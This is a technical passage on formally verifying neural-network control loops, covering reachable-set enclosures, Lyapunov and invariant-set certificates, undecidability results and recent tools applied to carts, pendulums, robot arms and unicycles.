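This growth is probably unavoidable in general. A ReLU network can store each bit of a bounded tape in its own coordinate, round every coordinate to 0 or 1 at the start of each step, and then compute the next configuration. The rounding removes all errors below 1/4 before they accumulate. Reachability is therefore PSPACE-hard even with noise this large if the number of coordinates can grow, and the hard instances no longer depend on unrealistically precise numbers.

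## What a verifier can prove about a trained feedback loop

An engineer who has trained a controller has one claim to check about one network and one model of the plant, for example that the loop never enters a dangerous region. The undecidability theorems do not rule out a proof of that claim.

Most published work avoids the undecidable question by fixing the number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, includes a time horizon T in its definition of a neural feedback system, along with the controller, the starting states and the unsafe states. Guarantees without a time limit come from certificates, usually a Lyapunov function or a set of states that the loop never leaves.

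### A stability proof in one line

Let A have the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.5). The system x → σ(Ax) is then a network of two clipping units that feeds its output back to itself. Multiplying out the squares gives |Ax|² = 0.41|x|², and clipping never lengthens a vector, so

|σ(Ax)| ≤ |Ax| = √0.41·|x| ≈ 0.64|x|.

Every step shrinks the distance from the origin by at least this factor, so the system is globally asymptotically stable.

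Now change the entry 0.4 to 1.2. The state (0, 1) moves to σ(1.2, 0.5) = (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 away from the origin, so the argument fails. But the new system is stable too. With V(x) = x₁² + 3x₂²,

V(Ax) = (0.5x₁ + 1.2x₂)² + 3(−0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂)² = 0.73x₁² + 2.19x₂² = 0.73·V(x),

and clipping cannot increase V, because it never increases the absolute value of a coordinate. Ordinary distance was the wrong measure for this matrix.

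The 3 × 3 saturated-linear system with r = 0.9 takes every state to the origin in a bounded number of steps, but no function V(x) = d₁x₁² + d₂x₂² + d₃x₃² with positive weights decreases at every step. For small s, the system moves (s, 0, 0) to (0, s, 2s), so a decrease requires d₂ + 4d₃ < d₁. It also moves (0, s, 0) to (1.8s, 0, 0), which requires 3.24d₁ < d₂ and contradicts the first condition. A program that tried only functions of this form would search forever, although Sontag's procedure confirms stability at the seventh image of the cube.

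### Reachable sets over a fixed horizon

Let f be the closed loop and X₀ the set of starting states. The reachable set after t steps is fᵗ(X₀). Because its exact shape can become complicated, most tools enclose it in something simpler, such as a box, and compute each enclosure from the one before. If none of the enclosures up to step T touches the unsafe region, no trajectory from X₀ enters that region within T steps, but this does not rule out entry at step T + 1. If an enclosure does touch the unsafe region, the overlap may consist entirely of states that no trajectory reaches.

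The modified two-unit system shows how this happens. Let X₀ be the square [−0.1, 0.1]², and let the states with x₁ ≥ 0.5 be unsafe. At each step, the verifier replaces a box with half-widths h₁ and h₂ with one with half-widths 0.5h₁ + 1.2h₂ and 0.4h₁ + 0.5h₂. The first half-width grows from 0.1 to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.23, and reaches 0.56 at the eighth step, so the verifier raises an alarm. The alarm is false, since V is at most 0.04 on X₀ and never increases, which keeps |x₁| at or below 0.2. It occurs because each new box has corners that no trajectory visits, and the next box must also allow for trajectories from those corners.

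In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured this effect for a rover with three state variables and a ReLU controller. They computed the states from which bounded sensor errors can cause a collision within a given time, once on a fine grid and once with the set-based tool NNV 2.0. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a time limit of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Random testing, by contrast, underestimates the set. For a predictive controller of the same rover, 10,000 simulated runs from each grid state missed many unsafe starting states that the grid method found.

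### Exact sets and real unsafe runs

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute reachable sets without this loss using hybrid zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. A hybrid zonotope adds variables restricted to −1 or 1, and linear equations that link all the variables. Each setting of the two-valued variables gives one convex piece, so a short description can represent a union of very many pieces.

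Each unstable ReLU unit, one whose input can have either sign, adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations to the description of the set. The description therefore grows linearly with the number of unstable units, even though the number of pieces can double with each one. Checking whether the set meets the unsafe region can still be hard, because a solver may have to try many settings of the binary variables.

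The method can limit this work by replacing some units with a relaxation. For a unit with inputs in [−1, 3], the graph of ReLU is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (3, 3). The relaxation allows any point in the triangle with these corners, so for input 0 the output may be anything from 0 to 0.75. The method keeps the units with the largest triangles exact and relaxes the rest.

Zhang and Xu store pairs of an initial state and the state it reaches at a given time. Restricting the initial state to X₀ gives the forward reachable set. Restricting the later state to the unsafe region gives the backward reachable set, which contains every initial state that leads there. If the sets are exact, any point in an overlap yields an actual unsafe run.

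The test system is two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with eight memory units imitates a predictive controller. Over the first five states of each run, which span 0.4 seconds, the number of unstable units rises from three to nine, so the last set has at most 2⁹ = 512 pieces. For a small unsafe box, the backward set contained all the starts in X₀ that reach it at the fifth state. The results apply to a model of the carts, which is also a recurrent network, with four memory units. The model's deviation from real carts is a separate source of error.

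### Sets that the loop never leaves

A set S is invariant if f(S) lies inside S. If S also contains X₀ and no unsafe state, the loop is safe forever, because a trajectory that starts in S never leaves it. For the modified two-unit system, the ellipse x₁² + 3x₂² ≤ 0.04 is such a set. Checking invariance involves only one step of the loop, so it is decidable when f is piecewise affine and S is a finite union of polyhedra. If the check fails, a different set may still be invariant.

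Reachable sets can supply candidates. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) enclosed the states of a unicycle, a simple model of a steered vehicle, in boxes. The box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, so a vehicle that enters the box for step 22 can never leave it. If the earlier boxes avoid all obstacles, the 23-step calculation proves that the vehicle is safe for all time.

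Control theory is another source of invariant sets. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a proof that any command within an allowed range keeps the plant inside an invariant set. The verifier then only has to check that the network chooses an allowed command in every state of that set. For ReLU networks and polynomial rules, this check is decidable and involves only a single pass through the network. If the check succeeds, the existing proof shows that the plant stays in the set indefinitely.

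In one study, researchers checked eight networks, each with 270 ReLU units, that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. They proved two safe for intruders in level flight, though the proofs, which took about 20 minutes each, do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". The other six networks broke the safety rules in between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of the state space. Breaking a rule does not always cause a collision, since the rules may be stricter than necessary, but one of the counterexamples leads to a near-collision six seconds later. An airship controller in the same study performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

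A verifier can also check, before a controller is trained, whether any controller could succeed. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) computes inner and outer bounds on the largest set in which some choice of commands can keep the plant. If a starting state lies outside the outer bound, that proves no controller with the same input limits can succeed from there.

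### Lyapunov functions, region by region

A Lyapunov function proves convergence, and it can also limit how many steps a verifier must check to answer a safety question. In the modified two-unit system, V is at most 4 on the square [−1, 1]² and at least 0.25 wherever x₁ ≥ 0.5. From step 9 on, V is at most 4 × 0.73⁹, or about 0.24, so no trajectory that starts in the square can be in that region. The verifier therefore only needs to check the first eight steps to determine whether any such trajectory ever reaches it.

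For neural controllers, the Lyapunov function is often a second neural network. Training makes it satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at sample points, and a verifier must then check all the points in between. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls this check the main challenge, because interval bounds often become useless on large regions and exact solvers do not scale.

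*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses a ReLU network for V, which divides the state space into regions on which V is affine. V is positive away from the origin if V(0) = 0 and V is positive at every other corner of a region. V must also decrease along every trajectory of the continuous-time plant ẋ = f(x). Its rate of change is ∇V·f(x), and ∇V is constant within each region, so the verifier only has to bound f there. If a region fails, the program adds a failing state to the training data, retrains V and repeats the check. A failing state rules out the current V, but the loop may still be stable.

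A pendulum with a neural controller took 11 seconds in total. A robot arm with four state variables took 53 minutes, and the final V had 3,010 regions. The final check of this V took 143 seconds of that time. Two leading general-purpose verifiers that treated the whole domain at once failed to finish the same check within an hour. An epidemic model with ten state variables and no controller took 77 seconds.

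Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a given V is co-NP-complete, even for the positivity condition alone. Their procedure for the second condition has no guaranteed time limit, because it keeps dividing a region until the bounds are good enough. Because of rounding, the procedure leaves out a cube around the origin that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction, so it does not cover the last part of the convergence. An eigenvalue test can often cover that part, if its result holds on a neighbourhood that contains the cube.

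The choice of domain needs more care. One of their examples is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂,

which is globally asymptotically stable although no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. A ReLU network with two layers of eight units passed the check on the square [−10, 10]² after 8.3 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole square as certified. But at (10, 10) the rate of change of x₁ is 90, so the trajectory leaves the square at once and enters a region where nobody checked V. The certificate by itself only proves convergence from level sets of V that fit inside the square.

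### Why some safe loops have no certificate

The first section's argument about missing certificates applies to any kind of certificate that a program can list and check, provided that no unsafe loop has one. If every safe loop with a rational starting state had such a certificate, we could decide safety by following the trajectory, looking for an unsafe state, and searching for a certificate in parallel, because one of the two searches would always succeed. So wherever safety is undecidable, some safe loops have no certificate of that kind.

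Invariant sets made of finitely many rational polyhedra meet these conditions, and so do proofs from a fixed list of axioms. For such proofs, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem provides an example. A counter program can list all consequences of the usual axioms of mathematics and stop if it finds a contradiction. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction turns this program into a ReLU controller for a plant with three state variables. If the axioms are consistent, the loop never reaches the STOP line, but no proof from these axioms shows this.

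A simple loop can be provably safe even though no invariant set made of finitely many polyhedra proves it. One example is the rotation with rows (3/5, −4/5) and (4/5, 3/5), started at (1/2, 0), with (0, 1/2) as the only unsafe state. The trajectory never reaches (0, 1/2), because every state after the start has a factor of 5 in its denominators. Now suppose a finite union of polyhedra S is invariant and contains the start. The trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle with radius 1/2, so S can miss at most finitely many points of the circle. But if S missed one point, it would also have to miss the point that the rotation moves there, the one before that, and so on, and these points are all different. So S contains the whole circle, including the unsafe state, and cannot prove that the loop is safe.

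In this example, arbitrarily small noise would make the unsafe state reachable. If a continuous piecewise-affine loop on a bounded region stays safe under some positive amount of noise, the graph search for noisy maps finds a finite, invariant collection of cubes that avoids the unsafe states. This collection is a polyhedral certificate, so if a safe loop of this kind has no such certificate, arbitrarily small noise could make it unsafe.

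For the stability of saturated-linear systems, the missing certificates are on the other side. Sontag's procedure eventually certifies every stable system f(x) = σ(Ax), while some unstable systems have no finite proof of their instability. The procedure stops when an image fᵏ(C) lies strictly inside the cube C = [−1, 1]ⁿ, and this k also gives a Lyapunov function. From step k on, the system is linear, so we can solve the equation AᵀPA = P − I for a matrix P, and

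V(x) = |x|² + |f(x)|² + … + |fᵏ⁻¹(x)|² + fᵏ(x)ᵀP fᵏ(x)

falls by exactly |x|² at each step inside the cube.

### Training a controller to be verifiable

One can train the controller so that a proof is easy to find. Chaudhury and colleagues do this by running a fast verifier, CROWN, at every training iteration. CROWN replaces each activation function with linear upper and lower bounds and combines these into a box around the next states. Gradient descent then adjusts the controller to move the boxes towards the goal and away from obstacles. Other terms in the loss penalise large boxes and differences between successive boxes.

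In one experiment they trained two unicycle controllers, one with a high penalty on the size of the boxes and one with a low penalty. The two controllers steered almost identically, and sampled trajectories covered nearly the same states, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the controller trained with the high penalty. How hard a proof is therefore depends on the controller's weights as well as its behaviour, and training can select weights that make the proof easier.

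The same method produced a controller for a quadrotor model with six state variables. The table compares the neural control loops from 2025 and 2026 described so far.

| Loop | States | Controller's hidden units | Result | Time | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two carts | 4 | 8, recurrent | exact reachable sets for 0.4 s | not reported | later times |
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 + 6 | Lyapunov function on a box | 11 s | tiny cube at the origin |
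| Robot arm | 4 | 4 × 64 | Lyapunov function, angles and speeds up to π/8 | 53 min | tiny cube at the origin |
| Unicycle | 3 | 16 + 32 + 16 | avoids obstacles for 24 steps | not reported | later steps |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 24 + 48 + 24 | avoids obstacles for 20 steps (8 s) | not reported | later steps |

Chaudhury and colleagues point out that penalties during training do not guarantee that the final controller meets its specification. A guarantee requires the final check, whose result is valid however the training went.

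One can also train the controller together with its Lyapunov function V. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) does this for continuous-time plants and reports certified regions between 5 and 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods. Its verifier was between 40 and 10,000 times as fast as dReal, a general solver for formulas about real numbers. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network designs that keep V positive away from the origin for any weights, which leaves fewer conditions to check. It leaves higher dimensions to future work.

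A controller that passes the final check has a certificate for the claim being checked, so it cannot be one of the hard instances for that claim. Other claims about the same loop may still be hard. The cube [0, 1]⁴ is an invariant set for the width-4 networks that simulate Turing machines, yet it is undecidable whether the state reaches a given box inside it. A Lyapunov function V restricts the loop much more than an invariant set does. If V falls by at least |x|² at every step, it eventually drops below its minimum on any closed target that excludes the origin, so we can decide whether a piecewise-affine loop reaches the target from a given rational start by following it for finitely many steps.

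No one knows how often ordinary training produces hard instances. Yarbrough and colleagues verified controllers for the pendulum and the robot arm that were already trained, which is some evidence that ordinary training does not always produce them. The evidence from benchmarks is weaker. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, but its controller and Lyapunov function were trained for certification. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that verifiers need to handle only ReLU units.

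When a verifier runs out of time, the loop might be unsafe, the bounds might be too loose, the certificate might be too large for the search, or no certificate of that kind might exist. For the robot arm, two verifiers ran for an hour without result on a Lyapunov function that a third confirmed in under three minutes.
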